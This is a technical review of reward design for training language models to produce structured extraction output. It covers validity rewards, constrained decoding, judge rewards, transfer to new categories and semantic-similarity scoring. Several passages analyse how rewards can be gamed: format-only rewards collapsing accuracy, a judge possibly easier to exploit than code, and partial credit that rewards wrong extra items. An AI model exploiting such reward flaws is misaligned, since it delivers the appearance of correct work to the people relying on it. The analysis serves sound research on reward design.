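- R_valid is 1 if the output parses.
- R_struct is 1 if every required key is present.
- R_format gives 0.5 for putting the record in a marked code block and 0.3 for labelling it as JSON.
- R_correct is the F1 between the output's content and the reference.
- R_length is −0.1 if the output is too short or too long.

The maximum reward is 2.9. A well-formed record with every value wrong receives 2.4, or 83% of the maximum. Under the key-and-length reward of Agarwal and colleagues, such a record receives 50% of the maximum.

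Hu and Wu chose the weights so that the model would learn syntax first, and it did. The validity reward levelled off within about 100 training steps, and content improved more slowly over the next 150. They suspect the heavier weights caused this order, though they did not measure the separate effects on the updates. The model may also have learned syntax first because closing brackets is easier to learn than getting the ingredients right.

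The results below are averages over three runs. Structural accuracy measures whether the output's structure is correct, and content accuracy combines word overlap with a grade from GPT-4. Outlines is a program that forces the output to follow the schema as the model generates it.

| Method | Valid JSON (%) | Structural accuracy (%) | Content accuracy (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
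| SFT | 72.1 | 65.4 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| DPO, valid outputs preferred to invalid ones | 88.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| RL-Struct | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| Outlines | 100.0 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 15.2 |

The share of invented keys also fell, from 14.1% after SFT to 1.5%, although no reward term checks for extra keys. When Hu and Wu removed the validity term, the share of valid JSON dropped from 92.1% to 68.3%. When they removed the term for required keys, structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6%. Content accuracy stayed between 83% and 85% in both cases, so the structural terms improved little besides structure. Most of the trained model's remaining failures were valid records with wrong values.

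Hu and Wu warn that the model may struggle with a schema it was not trained on. Outlines can take a new schema without retraining, and it produced better structure than training with the reward did.

### What forced validity leaves for a reward to teach

Outlines uses constrained decoding, as *Text2Event* did to block labels outside its schema. It sets the probability of every token that would make the record invalid to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

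Suppose the model has written the key "charge" for the Leeds arrest and assigns a probability of 0.5 to null, 0.3 to "armed robbery" and 0.2 to tokens that would break the JSON. Masking those tokens raises the probability of null, the correct answer, to 0.625 and that of the invented "armed robbery" to 0.375, an increase of the same proportion. Training with a reward can still teach the model to choose between the two valid values.

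Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of the first half of this. If P(y) is the probability of a complete answer y, and Z(y) is the product of the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, the constrained probability of a permitted answer is:

P_C(y) = P(y) / Z(y)

Z(y) is at most 1, so masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the constraint permits that answer and the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that differences in prompts and formats explained most of the accuracy losses that earlier papers had blamed on constrained decoding. Restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. However, the tests used mathematics and letter puzzles with simple JSON, not long extraction schemas.

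In practice the results vary more than the proof suggests. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that with constrained decoding, a weak model's accuracy rose from 0% to 75%, while that of the much larger Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. When Ferguson and colleagues tried the constrained modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer developers, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because these services accept only some schemas. All three rejected a résumé schema that had produced valid records in 62% of attempts when it was just included in the prompt.

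Accuracy sometimes fell even where the service accepted the schema. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that tracking the grammar may compete with attention to the document, but a separate program does the masking, so it should not use up the model's attention. The constrained mode also moved the schema from the prompt into a separate setting, and Nguyen and colleagues traced earlier losses to this kind of difference.

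Constrained decoding therefore removes much of the need for a validity reward when the schema is simple and the service supports it. Training is still useful when the decoder rejects the schema or the application needs speed, since Outlines ran at about a sixth of the usual rate in Hu and Wu's test. With either approach, output that fits the schema can still contain incorrect values.

### Instructions that no parser can check

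Suppose an instruction says "list the companies named in the report, but exclude subsidiaries". A list full of subsidiaries would still satisfy a schema that requires a list of strings, because whether a string names a subsidiary depends on what the report says about the company, which the schema cannot check.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, divide the constraints in an instruction into two kinds. Hard constraints, which cover length, format and required keywords, go to short Python programs. Soft constraints, such as style and content, go to QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Each side returns 1 if the response meets all of its constraints and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average:

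R = ½ (code score + judge score)

Peng and colleagues needed training instructions that were demanding but possible to satisfy. They used a language model to identify the constraints that existing responses already met, then added those constraints to the original instructions. This produced about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, without anyone having to write reference answers. About 77.7% of the constraints are soft, so code alone could not check most of them.

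They trained two models with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt. One of them, TULU 3 SFT, improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. The next table shows this model's results with one side of the reward removed. CFBench covers a broader range of constraints than IFEval.

| Reward | IFEval (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 63.0 |
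| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

With code checks alone as the reward, the model improved on IFEval but did worse on CFBench than before training. Rewarding only the constraints that a program could check seems to have made it somewhat worse at following the others.

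The judge is unreliable. In a preliminary test, Peng and colleagues gave the combined checker pairs of responses. It scored the better response higher in 61.3% of pairs that differed on a hard constraint and 48.1% of pairs that differed on a soft one. The judge often failed to separate good responses from bad, though 48.1% is not necessarily worse than guessing, because equal scores appear to count as failures. Rewards also rose fastest when the judge checked everything, possibly because a judge is easier to exploit than a program.

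The all-or-nothing judgement is another weakness for extraction. A list that breaks one soft constraint gets the same judge score as a list that breaks five, which brings back the sparse signal that Lu and colleagues had tried to avoid. The judge is also slow, taking up about 80% of each training step even with eight dedicated high-end processors. A smaller judge, trained to reproduce QwQ-32B's judgements, needed only one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval. Peng and colleagues tested general instructions, not extraction, so it is unknown how well the method would enforce an instruction such as "exclude subsidiaries".

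### Valid records with wrong values

In a small open experiment on school mathematics problems, rewarding form alone made a model much less accurate. The experimenter trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem, and rewarded it only for putting the final answer inside the requested tags. Compliance with the format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, after which compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060.

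This was a single run with a very small model, and the task was not extraction. A reward for correct answers might not have prevented the decline in every run, but a mixed reward, weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, raised both scores in the same set-up. Another option is to gate the reward. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) gives zero to an output that cannot be decoded and otherwise multiplies a form score by a content score, so a perfectly formed record with no correct content receives no reward. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) adds a judging model because its checks on form cannot distinguish grounded text from filler.

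By 2026, validity was close to solved on short, simple schemas. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that an 8B model followed the schemas in older tests 88 to 96% of the time before reinforcement learning, and nearly always after it. On harder schemas from real software projects, a standard form of reinforcement learning raised the rate from 60.55% to 69.44%, and the paper's method raised it to 81.10%.

Correct values lagged behind valid structure. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on text, transcribed images and meeting transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. It returned valid records 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly, and only 46.9% of its records were entirely correct. One model described someone as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music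 artist", an error that any schema validator would accept. Exact matching somewhat overstates the problem, because it also rejects "United States" where the reference has "American".

Models still struggled to produce valid output for long records. The benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues, published in February 2026, contains 12,867 gold values from 35 documents. Six leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced valid JSON in 107 of 210 attempts and passed 4.6% of the field checks. On the 369-field schema for company filings, none produced a valid record. A complete answer is about 24,000 tokens long, and many attempts ended in an empty reply or contained a stray comma before a closing bracket.

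The 4.6% pass rate mostly reflects the company filings, which account for 84% of the field checks. An invalid record fails every one of its checks. Without the filings, the pass rate was 28.0%. Some failures were unrelated to JSON, because Anthropic's service rejected documents of more than 100 pages. A simple repair program could fix the stray commas, though not necessarily the values around them. On sports results, 90% of the records were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which can fail a whole list of athletes for a structural error even when most of the individual values are right.

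Newer systems do better on long records when they can use tools. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6% at a cost of 27.8 cents per page on the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026. The documents and scoring differ from those of the February benchmark, so the two results do not measure progress on the same task.

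## 2025: Training for categories the model has not seen

A validator can check a new category as soon as someone adds it to the schema, but a reward for correct values needs gold annotations, which a new category doesn't have. Suppose an insurer adds the category "Weapon", with the fields object and user. For the sentence about Leeds, the correct new record has two items, "hammers" and "a gang". If training still scores outputs against the old gold annotation of 8 items, a perfect output gets an F1 of 16/18, or 0.89, while the same output without the new record gets 1.0, so the model would learn to ignore the new category.

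Researchers have therefore rewarded correct answers on known categories and hoped that the skill of applying a written definition carries over to new ones. In EventRL, this skill carried over only weakly for the stronger starting models. Two projects from 2025 reported much better results on unfamiliar data. Both named the new categories in the prompt; scoring is even harder when no list names the category. Both also had the model reason in writing before it answered, so it is difficult to tell how much the reward contributed.

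### A reward for following the annotation guide

People who annotate text usually work from a guide that defines each category and settles borderline cases. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *R1-RE*, put such a guide in the prompt of a 7B model and used GRPO to train it to identify relations. The task is narrower than full extraction because each sentence comes with two entities already marked, and the model chooses only the relation between them and its direction. For "Counseling interventions can be effective in preventing perinatal depression", the answer is treatment-for, from the first entity to the second.

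The model needs the guide because a category's name can mislead. "Hyponym-of" normally means "is a kind of", as a spaniel is a kind of dog, but the guide for psychiatric texts also applies it to parts of a whole and to alternative names.

An answer receives reward for correctness only if it has the right form and names a relation from the guide.

| Answer | Format | Relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
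| Right relation and direction | +1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, but with a relation from the guide | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unreadable, or a relation that the guide does not contain | −3 | not scored | −3 |

An undefined category therefore receives the same penalty as an unreadable reply. The exact reward values matter only when all three outcomes occur in the same group. If a group contains only two of them, rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. If four outputs score 3, −0.5, −0.5 and −3, the advantages are about +1.52, −0.12, −0.12 and −1.29, so the update strongly discourages the undefined relation and only slightly discourages the two that are defined but wrong.

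Dai and colleagues trained on each of two data sets and tested on the other. SemEval-2010 Task 8 covers general relations such as cause and effect. MDKG, a private collection, covers relations in mental illness, such as risk factor and treatment. Each test used 500 sentences, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | General relations | Psychiatric relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 35.2 |
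| SFT on general relations | 92.4 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on general relations | 91.8 | 65.8 |
| SFT on psychiatric relations | 51.3 | 90.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on psychiatric relations | 66.5 | 88.1 |

On the data set used for training, SFT led by 0.6 and 2.3 points, which could be chance. On the other data set, reinforcement learning led by 15.2 and 16.0 points, far too much to be explained by the choice of test sentences. Adding a third data set, on relations in scientific papers, raised the transfer scores by about four points in each direction, so training on more lists of relations seems to help.

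However, the categories in the second data set partly overlap with those the model was trained on. In the psychiatric guide, "risk factor" includes a leading cause, which is close to cause and effect, and "hyponym-of" includes the general relation between a component and a whole. Both data sets also use the same notation for direction, so some of the 28 to 31 points gained over the untrained model may come from learning to write answers in it.

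The gold annotations do not always follow the guide either. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about the hypothalamus, a brain region that may play a part in depressive behaviour, and its gold label is hyponym-of. The printed definition does not seem to support that label, so a model that applied the guide correctly would lose the reward.

### How much the reasoning contributes

The two training methods differed in more than the reward. In SFT the model learned to reproduce gold labels, which come without reasoning, while in GRPO it could write at any length before answering. Its replies grew from about 200 tokens to about 500 on one data set and 1,000 on the other. In one printed reply, about schizophrenia and antipsychotic drugs, the model compares the sentence with several definitions, rejects risk-factor-of and chooses treatment-for. It also considers and rejects "causes", which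 is not a relation in the guide.

The guide and the instruction to reason do not alone explain the result, since the untrained model had both and scored below 40%. Adding the guide to the SFT prompts raised accuracy on the other data set by roughly 10 points, but SFT still scored well below Dai and colleagues' method. They did not compare their method with SFT on written reasoning, so the gap could be due to the reasoning as much as the reward.

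Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, tested this more directly by turning the reasoning off. Their model sorted scanned documents rather than extracting records, but this task also requires choosing from a list in the prompt. They trained an 11B model on ten classes, including letters and budgets, and withheld six others, including invoices and emails. The table gives accuracy in percent on the six withheld classes.

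| Training | Prompt lists the six new classes | Prompt lists all 16 classes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.2 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 58.3 |
| … with reasoning switched off | 58.3 | 48.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 33.9 |

When only the new classes were listed, reinforcement learning led by 35 points, and switching off the reasoning cut that lead by 20. This drop overstates how much the reasoning itself contributed, because without it the model broke the answer format in about a third of its replies, and a program could not reliably read the class from those.

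The SFT model mostly kept using its old classes. Jungo and Fischer gave it documents from the ten old classes but listed only the six new ones in the prompt, so no permitted answer was correct. The model still gave the correct but unlisted old label for 76.8% of the documents, compared with 9.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Applying reinforcement learning after SFT reduced the figure only to 54.5%, and the model began inventing classes such as "scientific journal article".

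Jungo and Fischer report no score for the untrained model on the withheld classes. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to handle new classes, or it may just have damaged an existing ability less than SFT did.

### Better annotations, reasoning and reward compared

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, measured the contribution of written reasoning separately. Their system, ReasoningNER, finds names and terms in a text and assigns each to a category from the prompt. They trained it in three stages:

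1. **Generate reasoning.** DeepSeek-R1 re-annotated sentences from an existing collection, Pile-NER, and explained its choices. Huang and colleagues discarded records that broke the schema or left an entity unexplained. A second model graded the remaining explanations from 0 to 10, and only those scoring at least 9 stayed in, which left 45,787 examples.
2. **Fine-tune.** The model learned by SFT to reproduce the reasoning and the entities.
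3. **Reinforce.** GRPO trained it further on 4,703 examples from other data sets, with 16 outputs per prompt.

The reward in the third stage is:

R = 10 F1 + S

S is 1 if the output is well formed and uses only permitted categories, and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to a sentence with four gold entities.

| Output | F1 | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 1.00 | 1 | 11.00 |
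| One entity left out | 0.86 | 1 | 9.57 |
| One entity in a wrong but permitted category | 0.75 | 1 | 8.50 |
| One entity in a forbidden category | 0.75 | 0 | 7.50 |
| Two entities in forbidden categories | 0.50 | 0 | 5.00 |

An output with one forbidden category loses 3.5 of the 11 points. F1 accounts for 2.5 of these, as it would for any wrong label, and the schema term S accounts for the other 1. A second forbidden category loses only 2.5 more, since S is already zero. Omitting an entity loses 1.43, so leaving out a doubtful entity is the least penalized mistake. Huang and colleagues subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the sizes of these differences carry through to the update.

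This weighting is almost the reverse of RL-Struct's, which put structure above content. Here, an output that fits the schema but contains no correct entity gets 1 point out of 11.

Huang and colleagues added the stages one at a time to a model with 1.7 billion parameters to see what each contributed. Scores are average F1 on seven data sets. Five cover artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science, and two contain queries about films and restaurants.

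| Training | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | |
| SFT on the original Pile-NER annotations | 40.3 | +8.4 |
| SFT on the new annotations, without reasoning | 60.6 | +20.3 |
| SFT on the new annotations, with reasoning | 63.0 | +2.4 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 65.1 | +2.1 |

Better annotations helped far more than either reasoning or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, produced them, so most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's answers. Part of the final 2.1-point gain may also come from data, because the third stage added examples from 13 other data sets. Huang and colleagues report no run that used those examples for SFT instead.

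Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's average F1 from 70.2 to 72.4, but F1 rose only from 76.0 to 76.3 on film queries and fell from 57.6 to 56.8 on restaurant queries. The other five data sets must therefore have gained about three points on average. Their categories include people, organisations and places, which the reinforcement learning data also label, while the film and restaurant queries involve less common categories such as plot and cuisine. So the reward may have improved extraction more for familiar categories than for new ones.

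The film and restaurant data were probably also new to the model. The paper's text describes them as part of the pool for reinforcement learning, but the counts in its appendix add up to exactly 4,703 examples without them.

ReasoningNER's prompts list category names without definitions, so it does not test whether a model can follow a guide. In one printed reply, the model has to guess what "geographical social political" covers, and it takes several paragraphs to extract "John Ashcroft" from a ten-word sentence.

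### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Dai et al. and Jungo and Fischer both connect their results to the early 2025 claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind this claim differed widely. The original experiments used synthetic tasks and SFT without long written reasoning, and a later study of mathematics used only short training runs.

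Some of SFT's apparent weakness comes from its training prompts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on one fixed instruction kept following it when the instruction changed. Varying the prompts corrected this, and with written reasoning added, SFT matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. Jungo and Fischer's prompts listed the same ten classes throughout training, so their SFT model could learn the task while ignoring the list. Shuffling or shortening the list from one example to the next might have prevented much of the failure.

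SFT and reinforcement learning also usually train on different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that a typical comparison gives SFT one correct answer per problem, while reinforcement learning samples eight attempts. They trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of reasoning. SFT came close to reinforcement learning when trained on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total, made SFT perform as well as reinforcement learning, perhaps because a failed attempt can still contain sound steps. The best SFT mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but it still depended on the reward, because 90% of its answers came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained.

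These three papers suggest that R1-RE compared reinforcement learning with a weak form of SFT, though none of them studies extraction. A stronger form would train on many sampled answers per sentence, each with reasoning, and on varied lists of relations.

In extraction, "generalising" can mean handling new documents with the same categories, or new documents with new categories. The table separates these cases and adds results from *LA-RL*, in which You, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to extract relations from scientific papers. The figures are accuracy for the document-sorting and R1-RE tests, and F1 for scientific relations.

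| What was new in the test | Task | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Sorting modern documents instead of old scans | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| Documents | Scientific relations | 36.8 | 27.3 with plain GRPO, 56.7 with LA-RL |
| Categories | Sorting old scans into six withheld classes | 43.2 | 78.7 |
| Documents and categories | Psychiatric relations, after training on general ones | 49.8 | 65.8 |
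| Documents and categories | General relations, after training on psychiatric ones | 51.3 | 66.5 |

When only the documents changed, neither method was consistently better. SFT also scored higher, 60.6% to 52.5%, when Jungo and Fischer trained on images and tested on extracted text.

Much of LA-RL's lead of about 20 points probably comes from the chance to revise. The model extracts relations, names its own errors from a fixed list (such as a missing relation or reversed entities), and then revises the answer. A version that reviewed its answer without naming the errors scored 56.2, almost the same as LA-RL. LA-RL's reward combines the F1 for entities, twice the F1 for relations and a small bonus for format, and a second round of training also rewards the first attempt. You and colleagues started their SFT baseline from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO,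 which started from the untrained model, scored below this baseline even on the original data (37.0 against 59.6).

The gains from LA-RL nearly disappeared on new lists of relations. You and colleagues tested it on two other data sets without further training. It scored 35.5 on one and 13.5 on the other, compared with 33.8 and 11.6 for the untrained model.

*Agents-K1* (2026) reports a similar pattern for entities. Its model, trained by reinforcement learning, beat an untrained 32B model by 2.2 points of F1 on the kinds of data used in training, but by only 0.3 on held-out data sets. It remained well behind on relations. These two 2026 tests make R1-RE's large transfer gains look less typical, but R1-RE gave its model an easier task, with the entities supplied, and also a full guide.

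### When the name and the definition disagree

A stricter test would keep a familiar name and change its definition. Suppose the insurer redefines "Attack" to cover only violence against people. The attack on the shop in Leeds would no longer qualify, but a model that relies on the name would still return it.

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a model answers yes-or-no questions by following the names of the options or their definitions. The experimenter swaps the two definitions and changes nothing else. A model that follows the definitions switches to the other name, while a model that follows the names keeps the same one, which now has the opposite meaning.

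*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy ordinary language models lose when an option's name contradicts its definition. The drop was 55 points for a small Qwen model, 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 for Mistral-7B. On a test that could not be solved from the names alone, replacing meaningful names with "A" and "B" raised a 7B Qwen model's accuracy by 12 points, so the model could use the definitions, but the meaningful names had interfered.

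Training on a fixed schema does little to correct this. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, replaced category names such as "person" and "location" with the letters A to D and fine-tuned eight models. Average F1 fell by 0.17 when the prompt explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when it didn't. With thousands of examples, the models could learn each category without a definition. A matching reward has the same limitation. If a name or past examples are enough to get known categories right, the model receives the same reward whether or not it used the definition.

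Prior associations between words and categories also persisted after fine-tuning. Of the errors that Zhan and colleagues found in a fine-tuned Llama model, 38.2% were wrong categories. For example, in a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the model labelled "Permian" a location, although the data set's rules put such adjectival uses under "miscellaneous".

Several groups have tried to make definitions matter more. In the training data for *Just Pass Twice* (2026), 71% of categories occur ten times or fewer, which leaves little to memorise. In the paper's experiments, definitions with examples and borderline cases worked substantially better than generic ones. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-NER*, argue that new definitions often conflict with what a model has already learned about categories. Their system, which needs no reinforcement learning, first assigns each entity to one of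 14 broad types, such as person or medicine, and then uses the definitions to choose a specific category.

Good definitions take work to write. Adjali and colleagues had a language model write the guidelines for each event type from 10 annotated examples and 15 texts without that event. A category with no annotations would not have those annotated examples.

A category can also be defined by a single example. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Answer Lies Within*, gave a model one sentence that expressed a relation, without naming the relation, and asked whether a second sentence expressed it too. None of the test relations appeared in training. With reinforcement learning, a 14B model's F1 on one data set rose from 24.65 to 48.11. Guo and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with prompting and an older rule-based system, but not with SFT.

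Their reward gives 3 for a correct "yes", 1 for a correct "no", −3 for a false "yes" and −1 for a false "no". A correct answer can also earn a bonus if its explanation uses phrases typical of the relation. The values for "yes" are larger because only about one pair in eight matches, but GRPO cancels this weighting. All outputs in a group share the same gold answer, so a correct one scores 4 points more than a wrong one whether that answer is "yes" (3 against −1) or "no" (1 against −3). Apart from the bonus, the advantages are identical once GRPO subtracts the group mean.

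If a schema includes written definitions, researchers could give its categories arbitrary names that change from prompt to prompt, so that the model would need the definitions to answer correctly. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried this in their reinforcement learning.

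## 2025 to 2026: Scoring answers that have no single right wording

The prompts in R1-RE and ReasoningNER listed every permitted category, so a program could mark each label right or wrong. Many extraction fields have no such list. A report may give a drug's full name or its abbreviation, and two people would summarise the same contract clause in different words. A reward that accepts only the gold wording marks every other correct answer wrong.

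### Spelling variants and synonyms

The easiest case is a name with a few known spellings, such as the Afghan province spelled "paktya" in some gold annotations. If the gold answer is "paktya" and three of four outputs contain "paktia" while one contains "paktya", exact matching gives the misspelling an advantage of +1.73 and the usual spelling −0.58, so GRPO trains the model to produce the misspelling. The alias table in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* prevents this. The program converts the output and the gold answer to lower case, replaces "paktya" with "paktia" and "nimroz" with "nimruz", and then compares them.

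A second check tests whether the answer is one of the country's 34 provinces. The list of provinces comes from an outside reference because the gold annotations include entries such as "southern afghanistan", which is a region. On its own, this check would give full marks for naming any province, so the reward needs both checks.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), which concerns models that search for answers, describes a more general version in which the reward is 1 if the normalised answer equals any answer in an accepted set, and 0 otherwise. This works only if someone can list the variants in advance. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "dex" for "dexamethasone" and "hepatic carcinoma" for "liver cancer". A hand-written table of medical synonyms would need constant additions.

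Strict rules can reject many correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) examined mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% of them were right. The checker had rejected these mainly because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. Extraction fields often contain more ordinary language than mathematics answers do.

Fields also differ in how much tolerance they need. Ferguson and colleagues point out that in a credit agreement, the agreement's ID must match exactly, the principal may differ by rounding, and "ABC Corp" should count as "ABC Corporation". Their schema therefore states how to score each field as well as what to extract.

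### Discovery or invention

Category names are harder to score than values, because a new name may stand for something the annotators never considered. Suppose the instruction for the sentence about Leeds asks for all the important facts and lets the model add categories. One output adds the insurer's Weapon record, and another adds the Robbery record from the faulty output. The sentence supports Weapon but not Robbery, since it mentions no theft. The table compares two ways of scoring these outputs against the old gold annotation of 8 items.

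| Output | F1, counting every record | F1, ignoring unlisted categories |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 gold items | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus Weapon | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus Robbery | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The closed list in the middle column penalises a discovery as heavily as an invention, while the open list in the last column accepts both. Checking the values against the source does not distinguish them, because "attacked" and "a shop" appear in the sentence just as "hammers" and "a gang" do. The invented part is the category, which can only be checked against the meaning of the sentence.

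Some researchers accept the closed list. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) gives a positive reward for a correctly typed item, a negative one for a false positive or a wrong type, and zero for extracting nothing. If the annotators missed a valid item, a model that extracts it scores lower than one that extracts nothing. *Zero-Shot Open-Schema Entity Structure Discovery* (2025) drops the list of attributes, on the grounds that fixed lists miss information in fast-changing fields.

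Grouping offers a partial way out. *Towards a More Generalized Approach in Open Relation Extraction* (2025) defines the new relations as those that occur in the test data but not in the labelled data:

C_novel = C_test − C_known

The system has to group sentences that express the same new relation into one cluster. The clusters don't need names, so wording no longer matters, but scoring the clusters still requires annotated examples of the new relations.

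Without such examples, a matching reward cannot teach discovery. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) notes that if a checker rejects every answer in a subject area, training there can only plateau, because the model gets no useful signal. If the prompt defines a category, training on other categories may carry over to it, as in R1-RE, but a freely invented category has no definition for the model to apply.

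### Partial credit for similar meaning

For values, at least, a program can estimate how close two wordings are. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is near 1 for texts with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, built a reward on this measure and used it to train a 7B model released in September 2025. The reward is the average similarity over the set of expected fields, F:

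R = (1/|F|) Σ FieldSim(y_f, y*_f)

Here y_f is the model's value for field f and y*_f is the gold value. The reward is zero if the output is not valid JSON or lacks a required field. The comparison depends on the type of value:

- **Text**: the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
- **Numbers**: a score that falls with the relative difference.
- **Dates**: a score that halves for every 365 days of error.
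- **True or false**: 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
- **Lists**: the formula below.

For a predicted list P and a gold list G, the program computes the similarity s_ij of every predicted item i to every gold item j. It then finds the one-to-one matching M with the highest total similarity, using only pairs above a threshold of 0.35:

FieldSim(P, G) = 2 Σ s_ij / (|P| + |G|), summed over the pairs in M

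If every matched pair has a similarity of 1, this is ordinary F1. But with partial credit, a wrong item can raise the score. Suppose the gold list is "hammers" and "crowbars", and the model returns only "hammer", with a similarity of 0.9 to "hammers". The score is 2 × 0.9 / 3, or 0.60. If the model also wrongly adds "knives", with a similarity of 0.4 to "crowbars", the score rises to 2 × 1.3 / 4, or 0.65.

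An extra item generally raises the score if it adds a match with a similarity of more than half the current score. When the score is below 0.70, any such match that passes the 0.35 threshold will therefore raise it. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) avoids much of this by giving no reward for a similarity s up to the threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. With τ at 0.35, this rule would give the same lists 0.56 for "hammer" alone and 0.46 with "knives" added. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) instead adjusts each similarity for the typical similarity in the data, because explanations on the same subject tend to have high cosine values whether or not they agree.

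Wrong numbers and dates can also receive too much credit. A date that is 30 days late still gets about 94% of the credit. If the schema treats an invoice number as a number, 10482 scores almost 1 against 10483, though it refers to a different invoice. Godoy acknowledges a similar problem with names, where "John Smith" scores highly against "John P. Smith" even if the initial matters legally.

After each stage of training, Godoy tested the model on 1,000 held-out tasks. Since an invalid output earns zero, dividing the mean reward by the share of valid outputs gives the mean reward of the valid ones.

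| Stage | Mean reward | Valid JSON (%) | Reward per valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.232 | 42.7 | 0.543 |
| After SFT | 0.507 | 79.9 | 0.635 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.573 | 89.0 | 0.644 |

The figure in the last column hardly changed during the reinforcement learning stage. If it had stayed at 0.635, the rise in validity alone would have lifted the mean reward to 0.565, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gain. So the model mostly learned to produce valid JSON, although the reward was designed to recognise equivalent wordings. The values may have improved more than this calculation shows, because the newly valid outputs may have come from harder documents. But scoring invalid JSON as zero would have had much the same effect with a cruder measure of similarity.

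Godoy also reports a 35.4% improvement during reinforcement learning, from 0.488 to 0.661. However, 0.661 is the best single step out of 248, and the average settled at around 0.58 to 0.59. A printed training rule also looks wrong. It is meant to keep the KL divergence, which measures the model's drift from its starting point, between 1.5 and 3.5, but it strengthens the penalty on drift when drift is too low and weakens it when drift is too high.

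Extract-0 scored 0.573, compared with 0.457 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.464 for its o3 model. The score is the reward Extract-0 was trained on, and the test tasks come from the same synthetic data generator as its 280,128 training examples. Some of the generator's conventions would be hard to guess without seeing its data. In one printed example, the schema asks for a method's name as a single string, but the gold answer is a list of three names. A model that followed the schema and gave one of them could score at most 0.5 on that field under the list formula. The result shows that a small model can learn one generator's conventions for $196, including the cost of the data, but not that it extracts information better than GPT-4.1.

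### When synonyms cost nothing

Emotion recognition has an open list of categories, since a person in a video may be happy, wistful or quietly relieved. In *AffectGPT-RL* (May 2026), Lian, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to name the emotions in short clips in its own words. They object to token-level loss, much as EventRL did, because "joyful" and "awful" look alike as strings but have very different meanings.

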